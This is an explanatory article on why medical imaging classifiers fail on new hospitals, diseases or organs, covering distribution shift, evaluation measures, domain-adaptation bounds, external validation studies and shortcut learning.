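# Abstraction and cross-domain transfer in AI systems: why a diagnostic model may fail on unfamiliar conditions

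## What abstraction and transfer mean for a diagnostic model

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan, and returns a judgement about disease. Most current models are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's weights, which are millions of internal numbers, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images, without anyone writing rules for recognising pneumonia. Those examples come from particular hospitals, scanners and patients, and cover particular diseases. In use, the model is given images of other patients, often from other places, and eventually an image unlike any in its training set. How well it performs on that image depends on what it has learned to keep and to ignore (abstraction) and on how far that learning carries over to new cases (transfer).

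Take a classifier trained on chest X-rays from one hospital. It covers pneumonia, an infection that often shows as a whitish patch in the lung; effusion, a pool of fluid between the lung and the chest wall; and an enlarged heart. On new patients from the same hospital it does well. Now suppose that it receives

(a) a chest X-ray from another hospital,

(b) a chest X-ray of a patient with a lung tumour, a disease for which it has no label,

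(c) a CT scan of a kidney.

In case (a), the output should be the same as if the patient had gone to the first hospital. In case (b), a sensible output would flag the lung as abnormal and withhold all three labels. The standard for case (c) is harder to state, because it makes no sense to ask whether a kidney has pneumonia. We might want the classifier to reject the image, or we might hope that a model that has learned how fluid and dense tissue look in a chest would also be of some use on a kidney.

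### From the image to the answer

The classifier has two parts. An X-ray enters as a grid of brightness values, perhaps 224 by 224, or about 50,000 numbers. The first part, the encoder, passes this grid through a long series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The last layer outputs a much shorter list, typically about a thousand numbers, called features. Engineers don't assign meanings to these features. One may increase when fluid blunts the sharp angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, but many don't correspond to anything a radiologist would name.

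The second part, the final classifier, is very simple. For each disease it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training begins with random weights in both parts. For each labelled image, the procedure computes a penalty from the model's output p for each disease. The penalty is −log(p) if the patient has the disease and −log(1 − p) if not. If the patient has pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The model can learn any clue that lowers the penalty, whether or not it makes anatomical sense. This includes shortcuts, which are clues that predict the label in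 the training data but not in the conditions of use.

The list of labels is fixed before training starts, which matters a good deal for (b) and (c). The classifier outputs three probabilities for any image. Three low probabilities are the closest it can get to "none of these", but they are also the correct output for a healthy chest. The patient with the tumour can therefore get the same result as someone with nothing wrong.

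### Domains and measures

A domain is a source of cases with its own patients, equipment and labelling habits, such as one hospital, one type of scanner or one organ. Cases from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and cases from a different source are out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. All three images above involve a shift, though the shifts differ greatly in size. An external validation tests a finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data, and (a) is an example of one case in such a test.

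One of the two measures that recur in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. For example, if two patients with pneumonia receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five would leave it unchanged, but a doctor who acts on every score above 0.5 would then miss both patients with pneumonia instead of one.

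The Dice score measures how closely the region a model outlines, such as a kidney or a tumour within it, matches the true region. It is twice the area the two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the model marks 100 pixels, the radiologist marks 60, and 40 pixels are marked by both, the score is 80/160, or 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

### Keeping what matters

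Both measures record how often a model succeeds, but not whether it has learned anything general. Assessing that requires the concept of abstraction, which means keeping what cases have in common for a purpose and dropping what varies, so that the result can be used again on new cases. A classifier that has abstracted well from its pneumonia cases responds to the patch in the lung, regardless of the patient's size or the machine's brightness setting.

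The phrase "for a purpose" matters in this definition because the purpose determines which details the encoder should drop. Suppose the question is whether there is a mass. A mass is a finding, a visible property that a radiologist would report, as distinct from the disease it points to. A mass in the lung and a mass in the kidney can both appear as a rounded region that differs from its surroundings, so the encoder should drop the identity of the organ, and features that ignore it would work equally well in both places. If the question is which cancer it is, the encoder must keep the organ, which is among the first things one needs to know because lung cancer and kidney cancer are different diseases with different treatments. The organ alone does not settle the diagnosis, however, because kidney cancer can spread to the lung.

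There is no single best level of abstraction. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, a study of how people carry a solution from one subject to another, Gick and Holyoak (1980) suggested that the most useful level is the one at which two problems correspond best. A very detailed description of the problems includes relations that do not match, while a very abstract one leaves out correspondences that matter. By that criterion, the best level depends on which two problems are being compared.

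An encoder cannot shift in this way once training has stopped. If it produces the same features for a lung mass and a kidney mass, no classifier placed on top can separate them. For the chest classifier, we cannot tell in advance whether its encoder will do this. Every training image showed a chest, so the organ never varied, and training did not favor either preserving or removing information about it.

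Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a more demanding standard. On her account, abstracting a concept means extending it to novel situations through analogy, by mapping the essence of one situation onto another. Her example is "bridge". A vision system may correctly label a photograph of the Golden Gate, but people also understand the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song and a bridge across the gender gap. Mitchell also uses letter puzzles. If abc changes to abd, what does ppqqrrss change to? Most people would probably say ppqqrrtt, still advancing the last item but treating each pair of letters as a single item.

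Much of the difficulty in making an analogy lies in finding a description that makes it visible. Mitchell reviews a program by Lovett and colleagues that solved 56 of the 60 problems in Raven's matrices, a standard test of visual patterns. But people had already divided the pictures into objects, and programmers had supplied the attributes and relations for the program to look for. Mitchell argues that people build the description and find the analogy at the same time, using each to correct the other. In a chest classifier, by contrast, the way the encoder describes images is fixed before anyone asks about a kidney. Mitchell also judged that no AI system in 2021 was anywhere close to humanlike abstraction, but her account of what abstraction is does not depend on that judgement.

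### Degrees of generalisation

Mitchell starts from concepts, whereas Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from novelty. He informally defines generalisation as "the ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations", and distinguishes two kinds. System-centric generalisation concerns situations new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation concerns situations new to both the system and its developers. If the engineers know that the second hospital's machine produces darker images, and darken half of the training images to prepare for this, then success on (a) is partly due to their foresight. Crediting all of it to the model would be a mistake, as would expecting the same success at a third hospital whose peculiarities no one foresaw.

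Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples from a known distribution for a known task, given plenty of training examples. His example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation is the ability of an open-ended system to handle entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to earlier ones.

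Classifying images from next week's patients at the first hospital requires only local generalisation. The image from the second hospital is a borderline case, because Chollet counts tolerance to anticipated disturbances as local, and how much of the change was anticipated will vary between hospitals. Giving a useful answer about the kidney, with no kidney images in training, would require far more than local generalisation, though one such success would not make the classifier a broad system in Chollet's sense, let alone an extreme one. An intermediate case would be a model that had learned masses from chest X-rays and kidneys from CT scans of healthy people, and was then given an image of a mass in a kidney. This would require compositional generalisation, which is the ability to handle a new combination of elements that were each learned in other combinations.

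Chollet's central argument is that skill at a task is poor evidence of generality, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can safely infer a general capacity to learn, because no one is born knowing chess. We cannot infer the same from the skill of a chess program or the chest classifier. A radiologist who reads chest X-rays expertly will at least recognise a kidney, having studied anatomy, whereas the classifier may have reached the same AUROC without that background.

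Chollet therefore proposes to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's proposal, doubts that this captures the whole of the broad everyday notion, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The dispute matters little for diagnostic models, because the efficiency is worth measuring whatever one calls it. If two models detect kidney tumours equally well, but one was trained on 50 labelled scans and the other on 50,000, the first has relied more on something it already had.

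### Three strengths of transfer

Transfer is better performance in one domain because of what was learned in another. Claims of transfer vary greatly in strength, depending on whether the weights, the features or only the training recipe moves to the new domain.

The strongest claim is that the weights transfer, which is tested by running the trained model unchanged on the new cases. For the second hospital, this is the whole test, and it is done through external validation. The chest classifier cannot be tested this way on the tumour or the kidney because it has no output for either. A model without a fixed label list might be, for instance one that accepts a written description of a disease along with the image. Using a model on a new task or disease without any training examples of it is called zero-shot use.

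A weaker claim is that the features transfer. To use them, one keeps the encoder unchanged and replaces the final classifier with one trained on a few labelled cases. The usual test is a linear probe. For example, one might run 50 labelled kidney scans through the chest encoder to get a thousand features per scan, then fit a single weighted sum of those features that separates scans with a tumour from scans without. If the probe does well on further scans, the features contain information about kidney tumours, even though the encoder wasn't trained to detect them. That information may not come from the training on chest X-rays, because even an encoder with random weights preserves much of the image. A fair experiment therefore runs the same probe on an untrained encoder, and only the difference in performance is evidence of what the chest training contributed.

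In the weakest case, only the network's design and training procedure carry over. Engineers collect thousands of labelled kidney scans, start again from random weights and obtain a good kidney model. It is useful to know that this works, and people often mean this when they call a method general, but in Chollet's terms the generality belongs to the developers. The kidney model uses nothing learned from chest X-rays, so by the definition above the trained X-ray classifier has transferred nothing.

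Fine-tuning, which means further training a model's weights on data from the new task, falls between the last two. It starts with the chest weights and changes them, and the starting point may matter less as the amount of kidney data grows. To find out how much it mattered, researchers have to compare the fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch on the same kidney data. The same caution applies to a pretrained model (or foundation model), which developers first train on a large, broad collection of data and then apply to many tasks. When someone reports that such a model "works on kidneys", readers need to know how many labelled kidney scans it took and which weights changed.

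### How far people transfer

People transfer knowledge less readily than comparisons with machines tend to assume. Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Without help, 8% of students found this solution. Others first read about a general who splits his army among many mined roads so that it converges on a fortress, and 76% of them succeeded when given a hint that the story might help. In a later experiment, students memorised the story along with two irrelevant ones. The problem was solved by 11 of 12 students with the hint and 3 of 15 without it, although both groups remembered the story equally well. These groups were small, but in a further experiment the success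 rate rose from 43% before the hint to 76% after it, and Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* later replicated the effect of the hint. The students had the knowledge but mostly failed to notice that it applied. Similarly, a model's features can contain enough information for a linear probe to detect a kidney tumour while the model's own final classifier makes no use of them.

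Physicians' skill also varies from case to case. In the 1970s, Elstein and colleagues observed physicians and students working through simulated patients. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reports that success on one case did not predict success on another; later studies found this even within a single specialty. Experts and students used the same strategy of forming early hypotheses and testing them, but the experts' hypotheses were better. A later review by Elstein and Schwarz (2002), *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, concludes that accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of the content. But knowledge may not be the whole explanation. In *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, Norman, Tugwell and colleagues gave residents and students a series of simulated patients. Most of their problem-solving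 scores correlated poorly even between two presentations of the same problem, which required identical knowledge.

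## How patients and images change between training and use

When the chest classifier moves to a second hospital, the patients, the machines and the labelling habits can all change, and each change affects the model differently. Probability notation helps to keep them apart. Let x be an image and y its label, say 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. Each domain has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the chance of meeting each combination of image and label there. It factors in two ways:

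P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) describes which images appear, regardless of label, and P(y) describes how common the disease is. P(y | x) is the chance that image x has label y, which the classifier estimates from its training cases. P(x | y) describes how images look among sick patients and among healthy ones. A distribution shift is a change in P(x, y), and we can classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

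### Four kinds of shift

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) provides a medical example of each kind. It describes three models that were trained on mammograms from Duke University to classify breast masses, then tested on mammograms from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells detection software.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), does not. Of the 78 test images from Duke, 63 came from GE machines and 15 from Hologic machines, whereas all 103 images from Emory came from Hologic machines. The mix of images differs, even if the correct label for any given image would be the same at both sites.

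In a prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Sick patients look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. At Duke, 36 of the 78 test images showed a malignant mass, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory. In the iCAD data, 447 of 449 masses were malignant.

In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes because the meaning of the label has changed. The models also classified the margin of each mass as smooth, blurred or spiky, which is a matter of judgement. One radiologist labelled all the Duke images and several labelled the Emory images, so the same margin might be labelled blurred at Duke and smooth at Emory.

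The set of labels can also change. The standard vocabulary for mammograms has five types of margin. The models had learned three of them, and iCAD's annotators recorded only whether a margin was spiky. The changes in probability described above don't cover this case, because they all assume a fixed list of values for y. How a model handles a disease missing from its list is a separate problem.

Shifts usually occur together. Moffett and colleagues also think it likely that some masses at the new sites looked unlike any in the training data, which is a change in P(x | y). The kinds of shift also overlap. If pneumonia becomes rarer, P(x) changes because fewer images show a patch in the lung, and P(y | x) changes because an ambiguous patch is now less likely to be pneumonia. This differs from a concept shift because "pneumonia" still means the same thing.

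Moving a model to a new organ usually changes the images, how common each condition is, what the labels mean, and which labels are needed. Kidney CT scans look nothing like chest X-rays, so the distribution of images, P(x), changes almost completely. There is no reason to expect the share of patients with a kidney tumour to match the share with pneumonia. Even a word used for both organs can change its meaning. Radiologists call a rounded 2 cm lesion a nodule in the lung, where "mass" starts at 3 cm, but they would call it a mass in the kidney. The list of labels also has to change, with cysts and kidney stones replacing pneumonia and effusion.

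The assumption that P(y | x) is constant also stops being useful when a model trained on chest X-rays is applied to kidney scans. If two hospitals produce similar chest X-rays, the assumption lets us infer the right labels at one from the labelled cases at the other. But no chest X-ray resembles a kidney scan, so we can't learn P(y | x) for kidney scans directly from the training cases.

### The same model at a different prevalence

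The chance that a positive result is right depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of sick patients, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of healthy ones. If 30% of the patients in an emergency department have the disease, then 300 of every 1,000 are sick, and the model flags 270 of them. It also flags 70 of the 700 healthy patients, so a positive result is right in 270 of 340 cases, or 79%.

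Now a screening clinic runs the same model on 1,000 people, of whom 2% have the disease. The model flags 18 of the 20 sick people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. A positive result is right in 18 of 116 cases, or about 16%. In general, if the prevalence is π, the chance that a positive result is right is

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

The model is the same in both places, and so are its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. Sensitivity depends only on the sick patients and specificity only on the healthy ones, while AUROC compares one patient from each group, so the relative size of the groups makes no difference. The clinic therefore can't tell from these measures alone that five out of six alarms are false. Negative results are more reliable at the clinic, where 99.8% are correct, than in the emergency department, where 95.5% are.

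Prevalence also affects the probabilities the model outputs. Suppose that an output of 0.7 was accurate at a prevalence of 30%, so 70% of patients with that output were sick, or odds of 7 to 3. To correct for the clinic's prevalence, we multiply these odds by the odds of disease in the clinic (2 to 98) and divide by the original odds of disease (30 to 70). This gives odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.1.

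Both calculations assume that P(x | y) is the same in the two places. That is doubtful for screening, which tends to find disease earlier, when it is smaller and harder to see. Sensitivity would then be below 90%, and an even smaller share of the positive results would be correct.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

Unless one knows exactly what has changed, it is not possible to calculate a model's new error rate in this way. It may still be possible to limit it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound for classifiers with two possible outputs. They call the training domain the source and the domain of use the target. A classifier's error in a domain is the share of cases there that it gets wrong. The bound is

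target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

Both d and λ depend on the set of rules that training could have produced, such as all possible settings of a particular network's weights. The term λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error for any single rule in that set.

The divergence, d, measures how much the images differ between the domains in ways that could affect these rules. Any two rules disagree on some share of the images in each domain, and half of d is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of rules. For example, if two rules disagree on 5% of images at the first hospital and 25% at the second, and no other pair shows a larger difference, then d/2 is 0.20.

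Suppose the chest classifier has a source error of 0.05, d/2 is 0.20, and λ is 0.02 because the best joint rule is wrong on 1% of images in each domain. The target error is then at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27. This is because the classifier is wrong on 5% of images at the first hospital and the best joint rule on 1%, so the two disagree on at most 6%. Their disagreement rate can be at most 20 percentage points higher at the second hospital, so it is at most 26%. The best joint rule is wrong on 1% of images there, so the classifier is wrong on at most 27%.

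The true error may be far lower than this, since the bound covers the worst case. Estimating d requires no labels from the second hospital. Ben-David and colleagues approximate such divergences by training another classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The divergence is larger when this classifier is more accurate. Their full theorem also includes a term for the uncertainty of estimating d from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. But calculating λ does require labels from the target, and without them one can only assume that it is small.

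The bound offers little reassurance if the best joint rule is poor. If two hospitals receive exactly the same kinds of images, d is zero. But if their radiologists give opposite labels to 30% of those images, any rule will be wrong about each of them at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 0.30. A classifier with a source error of 0.05 must then have a target error of at least 0.25. Concept shift enters the bound through λ, and making the two hospitals' images look more alike would not reduce it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that lowering the divergence may not be enough when no rule has a low error on both domains.

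The bound compares the errors of one rule, with the same two outputs, in two domains, so it does not apply when the labels differ. The chest classifier has no output for a kidney tumour, so it has no error rate for kidney tumours. The bound would apply if we posed a question that makes sense for both organs, such as whether the image shows a tumour. But a network can easily tell a chest X-ray from a kidney CT scan, so d/2 would be close to its maximum of 1, and we'd learn only that the error is at most 100%.

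### Robustness and causal models

The bound above compares one source with one target. Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a very wide range of shifts, and conclude in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that performs well across such a range must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the result of an intervention. For example, pneumonia and fever go together, but we can't tell from the correlation alone that curing the pneumonia lowers the fever, while cooling the patient does not cure the pneumonia.

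The theorem concerns agents, meaning any system that observes some variables and makes a decision, such as a classifier that picks a label. An agent's regret is how much worse its decisions are, on average, than the best possible ones. The shifts are what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, each of which changes one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by setting it to a constant or adding a fixed amount. Random mixtures of such interventions also count.

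Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under every one of these shifts, an approximate causal model of its environment can be reconstructed from its decisions under those shifts alone. With zero regret the reconstruction is exact, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

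The reconstruction works by finding the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose calling a patient sick is worth 3 units more than calling her healthy under one intervention, and 1 unit less under another. If one of the two interventions is chosen at random, the best decision changes when the first has a probability of 1/4, because 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. An observer can therefore work out the 3-to-1 ratio by seeing where an optimal agent changes its decision. Enough of these ratios determine the probabilities in the causal model.

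The theorem rests on several assumptions:

(i) The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine how good the decision was. This holds for labelling an image, but not for choosing a treatment that changes the patient's condition.

(ii) At least some shifts change which decision is best. Otherwise a single fixed policy would do everywhere.

(iii) The agent has low regret under local interventions on all the environment variables, including those it cannot observe.

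The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of outcomes but never their average. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She cannot relearn the job by making random decisions and watching what happens, so to keep judging the patients' risks well, she needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. They conclude that any medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model.

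If the chest classifier does well at three new hospitals, it has not necessarily learned a causal model. It has handled only three shifts, and perhaps those hospitals differed from the first only in the brightness of their images. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under all local interventions. They expect that robustness to a smaller set would still imply some causal knowledge, but they do not prove this. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that someone could extract causal information from the agent's decisions, not that some part of the network represents causes explicitly. The theorem does not cover a new organ, which replaces the variables instead of intervening on them.

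The result limits what one can expect from a single hospital's data. With enough labelled images, a model can learn P(x, y) at that hospital. But without further assumptions, P(x, y) does not determine whether the disease causes the appearance of the image or the other way round. More images from the same hospital would not settle this, so they could not by themselves guarantee robustness to every shift of this kind.

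### Measured drops at new institutions

Most published models do at least somewhat worse on images from elsewhere. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), a review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng, covers studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 that tested a deep-learning model on external data. According to AuntMinnie's news report *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, the review included 83 such studies describing 86 models. More than 80% of the models performed worse on the external data, and 24% performed substantially worse. These figures may not be typical of all models, since the review could only include models with a published external validation.

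Individual studies show how much the size of a drop can depend on study design. When Moffett and colleagues tested their three breast models at Emory, the AUROC for malignancy fell from 0.84 to 0.74, from 0.88 to 0.69 and from 0.88 to 0.80, an average loss of 0.12. But the samples were small, and the 95% confidence intervals for Duke and Emory overlapped for each model. The iCAD data can't resolve this uncertainty because they contain only two benign masses, so every comparison between a malignant and a benign mass would involve one of those two.

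Moffett and colleagues argue that background clues in the images do not explain the drop in accuracy of their main model, IAIA-BL, although reliance on clues peculiar to the training hospital is a common explanation for such drops. The model's strong responses at Emory fell almost entirely inside the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the masses. Emory's boxes were looser than Duke's, which would have raised this measure somewhat. Still, a model can evidently lose accuracy even when it responds to the correct part of the image.

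Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, report a more severe failure. They trained a model on about 10,000 images of skin lesions from Vienna, in seven diagnostic categories, and then tested it, without retraining, on images from Barcelona. The model detected 45.2% of melanomas in the Vienna test but only 18.6% in the Barcelona test. Its overall accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, but part of this drop is an artefact. The Vienna collection contains several photographs of some lesions, and the 81.7% comes from a test in which photographs of the same lesion could appear in both the training and the test data. When the researchers kept all photographs of each lesion in the same set, accuracy in Vienna was 79.5%. A better model might also have declined less, since this one missed more than half of the melanomas even in Vienna, and two networks pretrained on everyday photographs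 had higher overall accuracy there.

Vaussenat and colleagues also trained a pneumonia model on chest X-rays of children from Guangzhou and tested it on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. This time sensitivity stayed high, at 99.4%, but specificity was only 59.4%, so the model classified about four in ten normal X-rays as pneumonia. Its AUROC was still 0.949.

*Beyond In-Distribution Metrics* (Vijesh, Vasu and colleagues, 2026) studied segmentation rather than classification. Its models outlined the four chambers and two great vessels in images of hearts with birth defects. The researchers trained several networks on 71 CT scans from a hospital in Kochi, India, and 52 MRI scans from a public collection, then tested them on 110 CT scans from another public collection. The test scans came from a different type of scanner and from patients with a different mix of defects. nnU-Net, a widely used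 segmentation network, had the highest Dice score on held-out scans from the training sources, at 0.77, but scored only 0.51 on the new collection. On that collection, SwinUNETR scored 0.67, and a third network, designed for this kind of anatomy, scored only 0.15.

A developer choosing a network by its score on familiar data would therefore have chosen nnU-Net, whose Dice score on the new collection was 0.16 lower than SwinUNETR's. Vijesh and colleagues repeated each training run five times from different random starting points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck in training. But they used a single external collection, and the networks also prepared the images differently, so we can't conclude that SwinUNETR's architecture made it more robust. Removing the MRI scans from the training data lowered nnU-Net's score on the new CT scans from 0.51 to 0.36, but SwinUNETR's only from 0.67 to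 0.64.

### Different images or different labels

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that, for chest X-rays, such drops are due more to the labels than to the images. They trained models separately on four of the largest public collections, which total more than 200,000 X-rays, and tested each model on the other collections. Predictions of an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema) and effusion transferred best, and predictions of "infiltration", a loose term for a hazy area in the lung, transferred worst. For pneumonia, the model trained on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection did poorly elsewhere, and models trained on other collections did poorly on the NIH images but well on the remaining collections.

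Cohen and colleagues reason that if only the images had shifted, it would be surprising for more than half of the labels to transfer well while the others gave very variable results. This argument is weakened because some of the labelled findings are easier to see than others. An enlarged heart shows on almost any chest X-ray, whereas a small change in contrast can hide a faint patch, so a shift in the images could by itself reduce performance on some labels more than others.

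Their evidence from relabelling is stronger, because the image stays the same and only the reader changes. When other readers relabelled NIH images, their positive labels for pneumonia matched the original ones very poorly, with an F1 score (the Dice formula applied to two sets of positive cases) as low as 0.10. In another project, three readers of the same NIH images failed to agree on "airspace opacity" in 10% of cases and on "nodule/mass" in 6%. Software that extracts labels from written reports seems to be a smaller problem. On a different collection, two such programs contradicted each other on at most 0.6% of their definite labels. Cohen and colleagues therefore suspect that the labels differ because radiologists belong to different schools of thought and disagree about what is worth reporting.

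The breast study fits this view. The AUROC for classifying margins fell from 0.92–0.95 to 0.63–0.68 at Emory, a much larger drop than the 0.12 for malignancy. Margin labels depend on a radiologist's judgement, whereas biopsies confirmed the malignancy labels at every site.

If labels differ in this way, a low score in an external validation may mean that the model misread the images, or that it correctly applied the first hospital's definition of pneumonia but was scored against the second's. Cohen and colleagues recommend treating each output as defined by its training data, for example as "NIH Pneumonia" instead of pneumonia in general.

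Performance sometimes stays fairly high even when hospitals, countries and scanning protocols all change. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina, 2026) describes a model trained to detect bleeding inside the skull on 6,000 CT scans from a collection supplied by three institutions. Its AUROC was 0.980 on held-out scans from that collection, and 0.914 and 0.905 on two external ones. The task may be favourable because CT measures density on a standardised scale and fresh blood usually appears brighter than the surrounding brain. The paper describes the performance as consistent, and an AUROC above 0.9 is high compared with the other studies. But the model ranked a scan without bleeding above one with bleeding in about 9% of pairs on the external data, up from 2% on the original collection.

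## Why training favours clues that do not transfer

A model can also fail at a new hospital because it learned to predict the label from something other than the disease. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many known failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem, which they call shortcut learning. Shortcuts result from how training works, so they can appear even when the developers make no mistakes.

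### A scanner mark and a lesion

For each image, training changes the final classifier's weight on a feature in proportion to

(y − p) × feature

where y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and p is the model's output. If a patient is sick and p is only 0.5, every feature with a positive value gains weight, whether it responds to a patch in the lung or to a letter in the corner of the film. Over many patients, these changes roughly cancel for features unrelated to the label and add up for features that go with it. Training also passes the error y − p back through the encoder, so the features themselves come to respond to whatever predicts the label. As a survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), points out, the model receives images and labels but no information about how to solve the task.

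Suppose a scanner mark appears on the images of 95% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, perhaps because most of the sick patients come from a ward whose machine adds it. A true sign of the lesion appears in 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones. Half of the patients are sick, and the two clues are independent given the disease, so within both the sick and the healthy group, patients with and without the mark are equally likely to show the lesion sign.

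The best rule for these data adds the two clues' log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of odds. The mark contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 if it is present and −2.94 if it is absent. The lesion sign contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 or −1.73. The mark's contribution is larger, so it determines the diagnosis whenever the two clues disagree. For a patient with the mark but no lesion sign, the total z is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, which gives p = 0.77, so the rule classifies the patient as sick. For a patient with the lesion sign but no mark, z is −1.21 and the rule classifies the patient as healthy.

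This is the right rule to follow at the training hospital. Among 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients, the clues disagree in 370 cases, and the mark is right in 285 of them. The rule is right for 95% of all patients, compared with 85% for a rule that uses only the lesion sign. An ordinary test on held-out images from the same hospital would give the same figures, so it would not reveal the problem.

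At another hospital, the mark might appear on half of the images at random. The rule would still follow the mark, because the model gives the lesion sign too little weight to change any decision. The rule's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the lesion sign alone would still be right 85% of the time. The AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.68 rather than to 0.5, because the model has learned the lesion sign, which still usually ranks the sick above the healthy among patients who all have the mark or all lack it.

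Training a new final classifier on images where the mark is random could repair this, but only if the encoder had kept the lesion sign. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows, for a simplified network, that ordinary training is guaranteed to learn useful features only when the true clue is less noisy than the spurious one. In the example, the lesion sign is noisier than the mark, so this guarantee does not apply.

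### Why networks learn simple clues first

A network may rely mainly on a shortcut just because it is simpler than the true sign, even if it predicts no better. A mark with a fixed shape in a fixed corner is easier to detect than a lesion, which varies in size, position and outline.

Learning the easy clue first slows learning of the harder one, because training responds to errors and the easy clue removes most of them. In the example, suppose each clue is 1 when present and −1 when absent. At the start, p is 0.5 for everyone, and the average push on the lesion sign's weight, (y − p) × feature, is 0.35. Once the model has fitted the mark, large errors remain only for the 5% of patients whose mark is misleading, and the average push on the lesion sign falls to 0.067, less than a fifth of what it was. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives a similar slowdown for networks, which begins earlier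 when the spurious clue is simpler. It also shows that the spurious clue persists after the network has learned the true one. According to a theorem in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), a network's early output can depend almost entirely on a spurious clue even when the true clue is more predictive, provided the spurious clue is much less noisy relative to its strength.

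Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated an extreme form of this preference. They trained networks on images that combined either a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. In an artificial dataset with one simple clue and 249 complex ones, networks again used only the simple clue. But the other clues may still be present inside the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the dominant components of networks trained on the same digit-and-photograph task do respond to the photographs.

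Researchers disagree about what makes a clue simple. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of training dynamics, cites evidence that networks first learn how the classes differ on average, then how pairs of input values vary together, and later more intricate patterns. It also raises the possibility that networks learn patterns because they occur often, and that such patterns happen to be simple. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks use a few coarse variations in brightness even where many fine details would predict the label better. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) emphasises variance. In its test, a digit's colour matched the label 90% of the time and accounted for more of the variation between images than the digit's shape did. Scanner differences fit all of these descriptions,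 since a machine that produces darker images lowers the average brightness of every image it takes.

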